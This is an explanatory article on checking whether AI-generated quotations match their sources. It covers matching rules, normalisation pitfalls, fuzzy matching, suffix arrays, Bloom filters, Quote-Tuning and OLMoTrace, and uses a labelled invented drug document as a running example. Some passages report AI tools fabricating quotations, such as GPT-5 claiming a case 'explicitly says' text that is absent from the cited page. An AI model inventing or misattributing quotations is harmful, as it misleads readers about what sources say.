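# How to make AI quotations verbatim and easy to check

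## What checking a quotation can establish

AI systems often answer questions about documents that the person judging the answer has no time to read. One remedy is for the system to quote a sentence or two from the document next to its answer, so the reader can judge the answer against the quotation instead of the whole text. Developers also use quotations when they train and evaluate models, because the people they pay to judge answers, known as raters, could judge only a few if they had to read a forty-page report for each one.

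Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind presented an early system of this kind, GopherCite, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). It searched the web, wrote an answer and attached a passage from one of the pages it had found. Software kept the model from writing anything inside the quotation that was absent from the page, so raters did not have to confirm that the passage was genuine. They judged whether the answer was a reasonable reply and whether the passage was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

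*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured how much time quotations save. In the study, 31 crowd workers checked, sentence by sentence, whether the cited sources supported answers to 480 questions. Rewording quoted answers as close paraphrases raised the checking time by more than 40%, and some freer answers took up to three times as long. Readers only have to check that an exact quotation hasn't been taken out of context, whereas they must also compare a paraphrase's wording with the source. However, people found answers made up of quotations less useful. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four facts about the films and their directors, and the reader had to infer that the answer was no. A common compromise is therefore for the system to state its claim in its own words and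 attach a quotation.

Faster checking is not always more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, some with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw its search results and verbatim quotations were right 73.3% of the time. When the display also included the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, raters tended to accept its mistakes, and the overall gain disappeared. The small gain from quotations did not last either, as they made no significant difference once the pool of raters had more practice. A verbatim quotation guarantees little more than where the text came from. Jain and colleagues told their raters that the quoted text was guaranteed to come from the web page, but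 that it "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

### Attribution, citation and quotation

Researchers use the words "attribution", "citation" and "quotation" loosely. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* and distinguished between the terms. Attribution, the broadest, means linking generated text to the sources behind it. A citation is a marker, such as a number after a sentence, that refers to a source. A quotation puts an excerpt of the source's own words into the output. Citation is a goal in 75% of the papers, attribution in 62% and quotation in only 13% (some have more than one goal). The evidence is a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40% and a single sentence in 12%. A reader given a citation to a whole document still has to find the relevant passage.

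A quotation lets readers check a claim, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer. Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Menick and colleagues say their method does not try to guarantee that a quotation reflects the reason the model made the claim.

### Six questions about a quotation

The following document is invented, drug and company included:

> The dose was 1.5 mg. The drug reduced pain in mice. In the human trial it did not reduce pain in patients over 60. An early press release said the drug relieved pain in every patient; the company withdrew that statement.

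If an AI answer makes a claim (a single statement) about this drug and backs it with a quotation, six things can be right or wrong.

1. Do the quoted words occur in the source text?
2. Is their location given?
3. Does the text come from the source that the answer names?
4. Do the words entail the claim?
5. Do they represent the source as a whole?
6. Is the source right?

**Occurrence.** The source text is the stored text that software compares the quotation against. It can differ from the page or PDF that a person sees, because a program had to extract it. A quotation is a verbatim match if it occurs in the source text as one continuous string, after any stated normalisation. Normalisation means changes the software makes to both texts before comparing them, such as lowercasing or unifying quotation marks. For example, if the source text contains "The dose was 1.5 mg", the quotation "The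 dose was 15 mg" does not match. Software can detect this error without any medical knowledge, while a rater without the document would have no reason to suspect it.

**Location.** A span is a continuous stretch of the source text, given by its start and end positions. "The drug reduced pain in mice." starts at character 21 and ends just before character 51, counting from 0. A short quotation can match in several places. The words "pain in" occur three times in the document, so reporting only that they match doesn't show which sentence the answer relies on. A location also lets the reader look at the sentences on either side.

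**The named source.** Software that searches a whole collection may find the right words in the wrong document. In law the named source is often a particular page, and *Is this Citation on Point? (2026)* shows that a model can be bad at checking it. The test included legal passages that cited the wrong page. In 92% of the hard examples that GPT-5 wrongly accepted and where the passage quoted its source verbatim, the quoted words were not on the cited page. In one example, GPT-5 claimed that the case "explicitly says" a sentence that is not on the page, an error that an ordinary text search would have caught.

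A passage **entails** a claim if the claim must be true when the passage is true. "The drug reduced pain in mice" does not entail that the drug reduces pain in people, even if it is quoted exactly. Worledge and colleagues asked their annotators whether one could truthfully put "According to the source" in front of the claim. A claim that fails this test may still be true. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. No brief quotation could establish this, because the evidence would be a list of every president's occupations. A system that must support every claim with a quotation will be weak on negative and statistical claims.

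An exact quotation can still misrepresent its source. The words "the drug relieved pain in every patient" appear verbatim in the invented document, and taken alone they entail that the drug relieved every patient's pain. But the document reports them as a statement that the company withdrew, which someone who sees only the quotation cannot know.

**Whether the source is right.** The real dose might have been 2 mg, and neither reading the document nor comparing the quotation with it would reveal the error. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page that contained the slogan. Worledge and colleagues set the problem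 aside by assuming that pages from a Google search were trustworthy "within reason".

### Why a model can misquote a document it has in front of it

It may seem odd that occurrence needs checking at all when the document is part of the model's input. The reason lies in how a language model produces text. It works in tokens, units that are often parts of words. At each step the model takes all the text so far, including the document and the answer up to that point, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and the cycle repeats. If *x* is the input and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of a quotation, the probability that the model writes exactly that quotation is

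P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

Having the document in *x* makes the correct tokens much more likely. But no step fetches a sentence from the document, and an opening quotation mark is just another token with no power to switch the model into a copying mode. Small risks also add up. If a model got each token right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a 200-token quotation would come out perfect about 82% of the time. (Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration.)

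*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the errors. Its experiments suggest that models copy by a mixture of two methods. One is to keep track of position, so that the fortieth token of the copy comes from the fortieth token of the original. The other is to find a stretch of the input that resembles the last few tokens written, then write whatever came next there. The second method goes wrong when the input repeats itself. In the invented document, "pain in" is followed by "mice" in one sentence, "patients" in the next and "every patient" in the last. One more word of context is enough to tell these apart, but in a contract with several nearly identical clauses it might take a whole line.

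A short quotation from ordinary prose is probably easy for a current model to copy. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive strings, and the overview of copying experiments in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites one in which frontier models copied random strings almost flawlessly. When models do make errors, however, the errors can be hard to spot. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models replaced a correct token with a plausible wrong one, or kept copying past the end of the passage. Neither error looks wrong to someone who has only the quotation.

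Misquotation can also happen because nobody was copying from the source. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that, according to the site's *Editor’s Note* (2026), contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The reporter said he had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post in place of a direct quotation, according to 404 Media's *ars technica pulls article with ai fabricated quotes about ai generated article*. Editors can miss invented quotations because they read for sense, and such quotations usually make sense. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes discovering 26 quotations in his own book that did not hold up, after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

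### Which methods address which questions

The simplest method is matching, in which software searches the source text for the finished quotation. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break a rule at each step of generation. Here, the rule is that a quotation must copy the source. With a pointer, the model outputs a sentence number or a character range instead of the quoted words, and software inserts the text found there. Highlighting links a claim to a marked passage that the rater can open in the document. A support checker is a model that estimates whether a passage entails a claim.

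Two further methods use a judge, the person or model that makes the final decision, usually without having read the source. In a debate, two AI systems or people argue to the judge for opposing answers. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge and may be assigned to defend the wrong answer.

| Method | Do the words occur? | Location given? | Named source? | Entails the claim? | Represents the source? | Is the source right? |
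|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Yes | If the software reports it | If it searches only that source | No | No | No |
| Constrained decoding | Yes | If the software keeps track | If the rule admits only that source | No | No | No |
| Pointers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Highlighting | Rater can see | Yes | Yes | Rater decides | Rater can read further | No |
| Support checker | No | No | No | Estimate | Only if it reads beyond the quotation | No |
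| Debate with matched quotations | Yes | If the judge sees it | If matching covers only that source | Judge decides | Opponent can quote what is missing | No |
| Consultancy with matched quotations | Yes | If the judge sees it | If matching covers only that source | Judge decides | No opponent to object | No |

Every "yes" in the table concerns the stored source text. If the extraction program dropped the decimal point from "1.5 mg", a quotation of "15 mg" will pass.

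A support checker's result is useful only after another method has confirmed that the quotation is real. A model that invents evidence for a claim tends to invent evidence that fits, so a support checker given only the claim and the invented quotation will often find that the quotation supports the claim.

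## Matching a quotation against its source document

Searching the source text for a quotation takes one line of code. Deciding which differences to ignore is harder, because a rule loose enough to accept a curly apostrophe may also accept a wrong number.

A matching check has five steps:

1. Store the source text exactly as the model received it.
2. Normalise a copy of the source text and a copy of the quotation by the same rules. Keep a record of which original character each normalised character came from.
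3. Search the normalised source text for the normalised quotation as one continuous string. Search only the document or passage that the answer names.
4. Use the record from step 2 to convert the result into a start and end position in the stored text.
5. Record one of three outcomes: the quotation matched, it did not match, or the model never submitted it for checking.

The conversion in step 4 is necessary because normalisation changes the length of the text. If it removes four characters near the top of a document, every later position is off by four, and a highlight will start in the wrong place.

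An accurate quotation can fail a string search if the search leaves out part of the source or the stored text has been altered. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of facts about plants and animals, most of them backed by a quotation. The quotations had already passed a string search when the model produced them, but a second search, covering 5.4 million quotations in the finished database, found only 90.12%. The paper attributes much of the gap to the search. About 246,000 quotations came from fields that the search did not cover. The database also put a backslash before every quotation mark in the source text, so a quotation that contained a quotation mark could not match.

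Quotations that the model never submits for checking are easy to overlook. In the AI debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), software labelled each tagged quotation as verified or unverified and left untagged text alone. Invented words between ordinary quotation marks would get no label, and a reader might assume that they had passed the check. The remedy is to scan the finished answer for quotation marks and block quotes, and check every quotation found.

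A developer must also decide what happens to an answer when a quotation fails. *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model* describes the rules used by Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI. At first, its software withheld an answer if any quotation failed. By its own count, this blocked 10 to 12% of its answers, all of them correct. The software now requires at least one matched quotation and withholds the answer if a failed quotation still appears in the prose. Vaquill also counts "no source to check against" separately from failure, since a missing document doesn't show that the model invented anything.

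### What normalisation can hide

How much normalisation a system needs depends on the model. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and back each claim with a quotation. Of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 44.8% matched character for character and another 23.9% matched after normalisation. For the larger Claude Opus 5, 99.5% matched exactly and the remaining 0.5% matched after normalisation. Every quotation from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched exactly. A developer who uses a strong model can therefore use strict matching rules.

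The matching rules also affect the score. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested whether models quoted parents word for word. GPT-5.4's match rate rose from 46.9% to 59.4% when the check also ignored punctuation. The test used only ten interviews, but it shows why a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

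Vaquill offers a good principle: "Fold what a typesetter changed, never fold what an author wrote." It is hard to apply because a character that is only typography in one document can carry meaning in another.

**Punctuation.** Deleting it is the most dangerous of the common choices. Suppose a model misquotes the invented document from the previous section as "The dose was 15 mg". The software lowercases both texts and deletes the punctuation:

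- Source text: "The dose was 1.5 mg." becomes "the dose was 15 mg"
- Quotation: "The dose was 15 mg" becomes "the dose was 15 mg"

Deleting punctuation before comparing strings removes decimal points, so a dose ten times too high can pass as a verbatim match. Khan and colleagues used this rule, which did little harm because their sources were science-fiction stories, but it would be reckless for scientific papers. Python's standard punctuation list also includes < and >, so deleting everything on it makes "p < 0.05" and "p > 0.05" identical. If a system must ignore punctuation, it should keep all mathematical signs and every mark that touches a digit.

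Lowercasing both texts before comparing them helps when a model capitalises the first word of a quotation taken from the middle of a sentence. But it also makes "5 MW" (megawatts) match "5 mW" (milliwatts), which differ by a factor of a billion. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a stricter rule that changes only quotation marks, dashes and white space. A compromise is to ignore case only for the quotation's first letter.

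**Unicode forms.** Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can store some letters in more than one way. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines standard forms that remove such differences. NFC unifies the two versions of "é". NFKC does the same and also replaces special characters, such as the joined letters "ﬁ", with plain ones. NFKC is popular in matching software. Vaquill uses it, and so does *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which compares models' output with the text of published books. But NFKC also turns raised digits into ordinary ones, so "10⁵ cells" becomes "105 cells". The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and warns that NFKC loses information. NFC plus a short list of chosen replacements is safer.

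Changing curly quotation marks to straight ones, and long dashes to hyphens, is nearly harmless. Deleting quotation marks is worse because it can remove scare quotes, which would make a so-called "cure" read as a real one.

**Line-break hyphens.** A printed page may split "treatment" into "treat-" and "ment", and the software has to rejoin it. But if it removes every hyphen at the end of a line, it may change "the director re-signed" to "the director resigned". The software can search both with and without the hyphen, and flag any match that depends on removing it.

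Reducing every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space is usually safe. Removing all white space is reasonable for Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, but in English it makes "2 10 mg tablets" match "210 mg tablets".

To limit the damage from all of these, the software should show the reader the words at the matched position in the stored text, never the model's version of them. The reader in the dose example would then see "1.5 mg" beside a claim about 15 mg, and could spot the conflict.

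### Approximate matching

Some systems go further and accept a quotation that merely resembles part of the source text. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which treats each text as a set of distinct words. If *A* is the set of words in the quotation and *B* the set in the source passage, the similarity is

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of words the two have in common divided by the number that appear in either.

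The third sentence of the invented document is "In the human trial it did not reduce pain in patients over 60." It has 12 distinct words, counting "in" once. If a model drops "not", the quotation has 11 distinct words, all of them in the source sentence. The similarity is 11/12, or 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.7 even though the quotation now means the opposite of the source.

A threshold of 0.7 lets altered quotations pass. Replacing one word in a sentence of *n* distinct words gives a similarity of (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is above 0.7 for any sentence of six words or more. A sentence of 20 distinct words could have three replaced and still pass. Word sets also don't record word order, so "drug A outperformed drug B" and "drug B outperformed drug A" have a similarity of 1.

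Measures that account for word order are no better at detecting the missing "not". Python's difflib library computes 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching items and *T* is the total number in both texts. Counting by words, this gives the altered sentence a score of 24/25, or 0.96. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles profiles of experts from their public work, tries an exact match first and then accepts any passage with a similarity of at least 0.82. It rejected 41 of 311 quotations in one set of runs, so the check does catch bad quotations, but the altered sentence would pass on either measure. *mimeo* appropriately labels passing quotations "attested" rather than "verified".

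Raising the threshold lets fewer false matches through but rejects more real ones. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared three thresholds by hand on 115 citations, matching the titles of cited papers rather than quotations. At 80%, 24 invented citations passed. At 90% only 8 did, but at 95% the check increasingly rejected real papers whose titles differed slightly. No threshold solves the problem of the missing "not", because these measures count how much of the text changed, regardless of what the change means.

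Checking only part of a quotation can also miss an error. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026) verifies quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. A search of the invented document for "pain in patients over" would succeed even if the model had dropped "not" from the quotation.

*Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) also prints a function whose labels can mislead. It labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity is 0.8 or more. It also compares the quotation with the whole passage instead of the best-matching part, so a verbatim 100-character quotation from a 1,000-character passage would score 200/1,100, or 0.18, and be labeled "inaccurate".

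Approximate matching is still useful for finding the passage that a model was probably quoting. *TimeStampEval* (2025) uses it to locate quotations in recordings. An exact search would miss many of these quotations because transcription errors, contractions and editing make the written record differ from the automatic transcript.

Once the software has found the matching passage, it can either accept the model's near-match or replace it with the source's own words. If it accepts the near-match, the reader sees "In the human trial it did reduce pain" marked as approved. If it replaces the near-match, the reader sees "did not reduce pain". *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) uses replacement, with a threshold of 0.7. The new words are genuine, but they may no longer support the claim, or may come from a different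 sentence than the one the model meant. Whether the quotation supports the claim therefore has to be judged after the replacement.

### Ellipses, brackets and short quotations

A search for one continuous string rejects any quotation that leaves something out, even if the omission is fair. In *GRACE*, a dataset of questions about Canadian law, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that their model often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied, skipping the text between. They created a category called "assembled" for quotations whose pieces all occur verbatim in the act.

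Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces occur in the right section in their original order. They ignore pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two pieces must remain. Two false quotations from the invented document would pass:

- "The drug reduced pain in … patients over 60." The first piece comes from the sentence about mice and the second from the sentence about the human trial.
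- "In the human trial it … cured … pain in patients over 60." The word "cured" appears nowhere in the document, but it has only five characters, so the software ignores it.

A stricter rule would check every piece, however short, and require all of them to come from the same sentence. Even then, "it did … reduce pain" would pass, so the software should also display the omitted words. It may be better to ban ellipses altogether and let the model submit two separate quotations. For ten of the 14 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, at most about one quotation in a thousand depended on the ellipsis rule, so a ban would affect very few quotations.

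Square brackets also complicate matching. In "In the human trial [the drug] did not reduce pain", the bracketed words replace "it" and are not in the source. Software can check the text on either side of the brackets, but that check would also accept a wrong substitution, such as "[a rival drug]". Some sources contain brackets themselves, so the software should try a literal match first. If that fails, it should either reject the quotation or mark the bracketed words as the model's addition.

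Very short quotations match almost any text. *mimeo* accepts anything under 20 characters without checking it, because short strings are hard to match reliably. That is a reason to reject them instead, although none of the 311 quotations in its runs was that short. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* requires quotations to have at least two words and eight characters, and drops the rest.

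A string search also finds matches inside longer words and numbers, so a minimum length is not enough. The quotation "effective in patients" occurs inside "ineffective in patients", and "5 mg" occurs inside "1.5 mg". The software should therefore require a match to begin and end at the edge of a word or number. The usual word-boundary test treats a decimal point as a boundary and still finds "5 mg" in "1.5 mg", so numbers need a separate rule.

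Longer passages can repeat too, especially in contracts and in documents with a summary at the top. The software should return every position where the quotation occurs. If there are several, it can prompt the model for a longer quotation or show the reader all of them. Silently choosing the first one may send the reader to the wrong passage.

### When the stored text is wrong

Programs that extract source text from web pages, PDFs and scans can read straight across two columns, insert a page header mid-sentence, or attach a footnote number to the text before it. For example, "patients over 60" with a footnote 2 can become "patients over 602". Software that reads scanned pages can also confuse similar characters, such as the digit 1 and the letter l.

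Errors in the source text can make a correct quotation fail an exact search. An example document in the paper by Yeginbergen and colleagues gives a man's dates as "December 26, 1811 2013 March 23, 1904". The "2013" is left over from the Unicode number for a dash. The search would miss a quotation that restored the dash but find one that copied the stray number.

The stored copy of a source may contain text written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the figures and tables in their guidelines with GPT-4o transcriptions, so a quotation from a table can match the copy exactly and still repeat a transcription error. The copy may also be incomplete. *mimeo* cuts web pages off at 50,000 characters, so a quotation missing from its copy may still appear on the original page.

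A string search can't detect any of this. The practical remedy is to store each passage's page number and position on the page, so that a reader can open an image of the original. Matches in tables and scans should have their own label, especially when they contain numbers.

### A small test set

Vaquill recommends keeping deliberately damaged quotations as permanent tests. The following set covers the errors above. The first six rows use the invented document as the source text.

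| Source text | Quotation | Correct result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented document | "The drug reduced pain in mice." | Match, characters 21 to 51 | Positions refer to the normalised text |
| Invented document | "The dose was 15 mg" | No match | Software deletes punctuation |
| Invented document | "5 mg" | No match | Search ignores the edges of numbers |
| Invented document | Third sentence without "not" | No match | Software accepts near-matches |
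| Invented document | "pain in" | Too short, or three positions (before "mice", "patients" and "every patient") | Software returns only the first position |
| Invented document | "The drug reduced pain in … patients over 60." | No match | Ellipsis rule joins different sentences |
| "10⁵ cells" | "105 cells" | No match | Software uses NFKC |
| "a 5 MW source" | "a 5 mW source" | No match | Software lowercases everything |
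| "the patient’s dose" | "the patient's dose" | Match | Software doesn't unify apostrophes |
| "treat-" at a line end, then "ment" | "treatment" | Match | Software doesn't rejoin split words |
| "2 10 mg tablets" | "210 mg tablets" | No match | Software deletes all white space |
| Any document | A real sentence from another document | No match | Search covers the whole collection |
| Any document | An invented quotation in the answer's prose, without tags | Never submitted | Software doesn't scan the finished answer |

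A developer should also run an automatic test that submits a few hundred random sentences from the system's own stored documents as quotations. Each should match at the right position. The test should then change one digit or delete one "not" in every sentence that contains either, and submit the altered sentences. If an altered sentence still matches, either its new wording occurs elsewhere in the document or the matching rules have a fault.

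## Checking quotations against a very large collection

Some systems have no single document to check a quotation against. A model that answers without retrieving documents may repeat sentences from its training data with no record of which page they came from. The source text is then a whole collection, such as Wikipedia or all the trillions of tokens the model was trained on.

Scanning terabytes of text for every quotation would be far too slow, so the developer has to build an index in advance. The developer has to choose the normalisation rules before building the index, because changing them later means rebuilding it.

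A match in a larger collection is also weaker evidence, because more strings occur there by coincidence. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) tested strings from a large part of the Pile, a public collection of training text, and found that 79% of 10-character strings, 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings occurred elsewhere in that part. A minimum length adequate for one report is therefore too short for a large collection.

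### Suffix arrays

A suffix array is an index that finds any exact string, of any length, and every place where it occurs. A suffix is the stretch of text from a given word to the end. The invented document has 41 words and so has 41 suffixes. To build the array, the software:

1. numbers the words, starting from 0;
2. sorts all the suffixes alphabetically;
3. stores the starting position of each suffix, in sorted order.

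This is part of the result, ignoring case and punctuation:

| Place in sorted list | Stored position | Suffix begins |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | over 60 an early … |
| 21 | 32 | pain in every patient … |
| 22 | 8 | pain in mice in … |
| 23 | 19 | pain in patients over … |
| 24 | 35 | patient the company withdrew … |

Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other, so the three occurrences of "pain in" form one block. To find "pain in mice", the software starts at the middle of the list, place 21, and reads the text at the position stored there. That text begins "pain in every", which comes before "pain in mice" alphabetically, so the software discards the first 21 places and looks at the middle of the rest. Repeating this, it reaches place 22 on the fifth look, and the position stored there shows that the match starts at word 8. Doubling the size of the collection adds only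 one look, so searching a trillion words takes about 40 looks.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for collections totalling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for a stored position. The index for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days to build on one machine and filled 10 terabytes. Finding every occurrence of a string then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. A separator between documents prevents a match from spanning two of them.

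The index can be much smaller if searches can take longer. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text with a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes up 44% as much space as the text. Counting the occurrences of a short string took up to 0.4 seconds, and a string of 1,000 characters took 25 seconds in the largest collection.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter can be far smaller still, but it only shows whether a fragment is definitely absent or probably present. It doesn't record where the fragment occurs. It consists of a row of *m* bits, each 0 or 1, and *k* hash functions. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a string into a random-looking number, in this case a position in the row. The filter works as follows:

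1. Every bit starts at 0.
2. The software cuts the collection into fragments of a fixed length, such as 50 characters.
3. It runs each fragment through the *k* hash functions and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1.
4. To check a fragment of a quotation, it calculates that fragment's *k* positions. If any of those bits is 0, the fragment is not in the filter, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, the fragment is probably there.

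The answer is only "probably" because other fragments may have set the same bits. If the filter holds *n* fragments, the software has set a bit *kn* times, and any given bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), or approximately e^(−*kn*/*m*). An absent fragment passes only if all *k* of its bits are 1, so the false-positive rate is

*p* ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

With 10 bits per fragment (*m*/*n* = 10) and 7 hash functions (*k* = 7), the best number for 10 bits, the false-positive rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))^7, or about 0.8%. With the best *k*, the rate is about 0.6185^(*m*/*n*), according to the tutorial *Bloom filters*, so each additional bit per fragment cuts it by about 38%.

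A false positive rate of 0.8% is low enough for checking a long quotation. A 200-character quotation contains 176 overlapping fragments of 25 characters. If none of them were in the collection, one or two would probably pass by accident, but the chance of all 176 passing would be negligible.

Marone and Van Durme's filter for the Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text. It uses about 14 bits per fragment, for an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%. Marone and Van Durme measured a rate of 0.07% on newspaper articles published after the Pile was compiled.

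The filter is so small because it stores only non-overlapping fragments (characters 1 to 50, then 51 to 100, and so on). Storing a fragment for every starting character would take 14 bits per character, more than the text itself. However, the filter misses genuine quotations that don't contain a complete stored fragment. Only quotations of at least 99 characters are certain to contain one, and a genuine 60-character quotation has an 11 in 50 chance of being found.

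A Bloom filter works best as a quick first check. *StarCoder* (2023), which presents a model for writing code, describes a filter that flags generated code that overlaps the training data. Users can then look up the flagged code in a full search index.

### Why matching fragments is not enough

The sentence "The drug reduced pain in every patient" does not occur in the invented document, and the human trial contradicts it. Yet every three-word fragment of it occurs there:

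| Fragment | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| The drug reduced | Sentence about mice |
| drug reduced pain | Sentence about mice |
| reduced pain in | Sentence about mice |
| pain in every | Withdrawn press statement |
| in every patient | Withdrawn press statement |

The false sentence joins two real ones at the words they share, "pain in". A three-word fragment is too short to include words from both sides of that phrase. Four-word fragments would expose it, because "reduced pain in every" occurs nowhere in the document. In general, fragments of *n* words cannot detect a join where the two passages share *n* − 1 words or more.

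Longer fragments make this less likely, but a large collection contains many long shared phrases. Suppose one page contains "Smith was elected to the House of Representatives in 1990" and another contains "Jones was elected to the House of Representatives in 1994". Every 50-character fragment of "Smith was elected to the House of Representatives in 1994" occurs in the collection, because the two pages' sentences share 51 characters between the name and the last digit.

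If the fragments don't overlap, the two passages don't need to share any words. Marone and Van Durme's software treats matches exactly 50 characters apart as one string, without checking that the fragments were next to each other in the collection. They acknowledge that someone could exploit this, but consider it very unlikely to happen by accident. In their test on new newspaper articles, only isolated fragments matched.

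The remedy is to search for the whole quotation as one string, which a suffix array allows, and to require that it occurs within a single document.

### Quote-Tuning

Fragment checks are fast enough to use in training, where software may have to score hundreds of thousands of answers. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced a measure called QUIP-Score:

QUIP-Score = (25-character fragments of the answer that occur in the collection) / (all 25-character fragments of the answer).

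Weller and colleagues used Wikipedia as the collection. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% on average, while random documents from the Pile scored 17%, so a low score may reflect only common phrases. They also checked 200 model answers by hand and found false information in 20% of the answers that scored below 25%, and in 6% of those that scored above 75%.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, used this score to train models to quote more, a method they call Quote-Tuning. It has four steps:

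1. A model writes 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google.
2. Software calculates each answer's QUIP-Score against Wikipedia.
3. For each question, the software picks two answers of similar length whose scores differ by more than 10 percentage points. The higher-scoring answer is "preferred" and the other "rejected".
4. Training raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones.

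The reward depends only on quoting, and nobody checks whether the preferred answer is correct. The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Its training data is not public, so the researchers assumed that it included Wikipedia.

| Task | QUIP-Score before | QUIP-Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9% | 54.5% |
| Reddit questions, not used in training | 26.8% | 41.4% |
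| Continuing a Wikipedia passage (trained separately) | 25.7% | 59.2% |

On the Google questions, telling the original model to rely on Wikipedia gave 36.2%. Generating 32 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one gave 50.4%, but took much more computation per answer. Quote-Tuning also raised the scores of three other models by 10 to 15 points.

Answer quality stayed about the same on automatic measures. Overlap with the reference answers rose from 22.4% to 24.2% on the Google questions and fell from 18.8% to 18.3% on the Reddit questions. The Google reference answers come from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia-like wording would raise the overlap even if the answers were no better. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

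The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative ones fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. Some of the gain may come from the tuned model being more cautious. In an example from the 2024 version of *Verifiable by Design*, both models were asked whether rats are good at cooking. The original model wrote that they "are not known for their cooking abilities", and the tuned model replied that it had no information.

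Quote-Tuning shows that training can make a model repeat more of Wikipedia's wording, but the output is still not verified quotation. Nearly half of the fragments in the tuned model's answers to the Google questions had no match. The score also doesn't distinguish a few long quotations from many short ones, as Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge, so false sentences assembled from real fragments can score well. Readers still don't know which page to open to check a quotation.

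### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace does give locations. It is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool highlights parts of a model's answer that occur verbatim in that data and shows the documents they occur in. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a version that searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

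1. Starting from each position in the answer, find the longest string that occurs in the training data. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches must consist of whole words and cannot continue past a full stop.
2. Keep the matches whose tokens are least common, at a rate of about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches into a single highlight.
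5. Rank the documents by how well their words fit the question and answer.

The first step is fast because a suffix array can find the longest match with one search. Suppose the answer contains "reduced pain in every patient" and the training data is the invented document. The phrase is not in the sorted list, but it would come just before "reduced pain in mice". One of the two suffixes on either side of that place always starts with the longest match, so the software only has to compare the phrase with those two. Here the longest match is "reduced pain in". On 98 real conversations, tracing an answer took 4.46 seconds on average.

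Merging can make a false sentence look like a quotation. In "The drug reduced pain in every patient", the first step would find "The drug reduced pain in" and "pain in every patient". If both survive the second step, the tool merges them and highlights the whole sentence, although no document contains it. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) confirms that the parts of a highlighted passage may come from different documents, so a reader has to open the documents to check whether they do.

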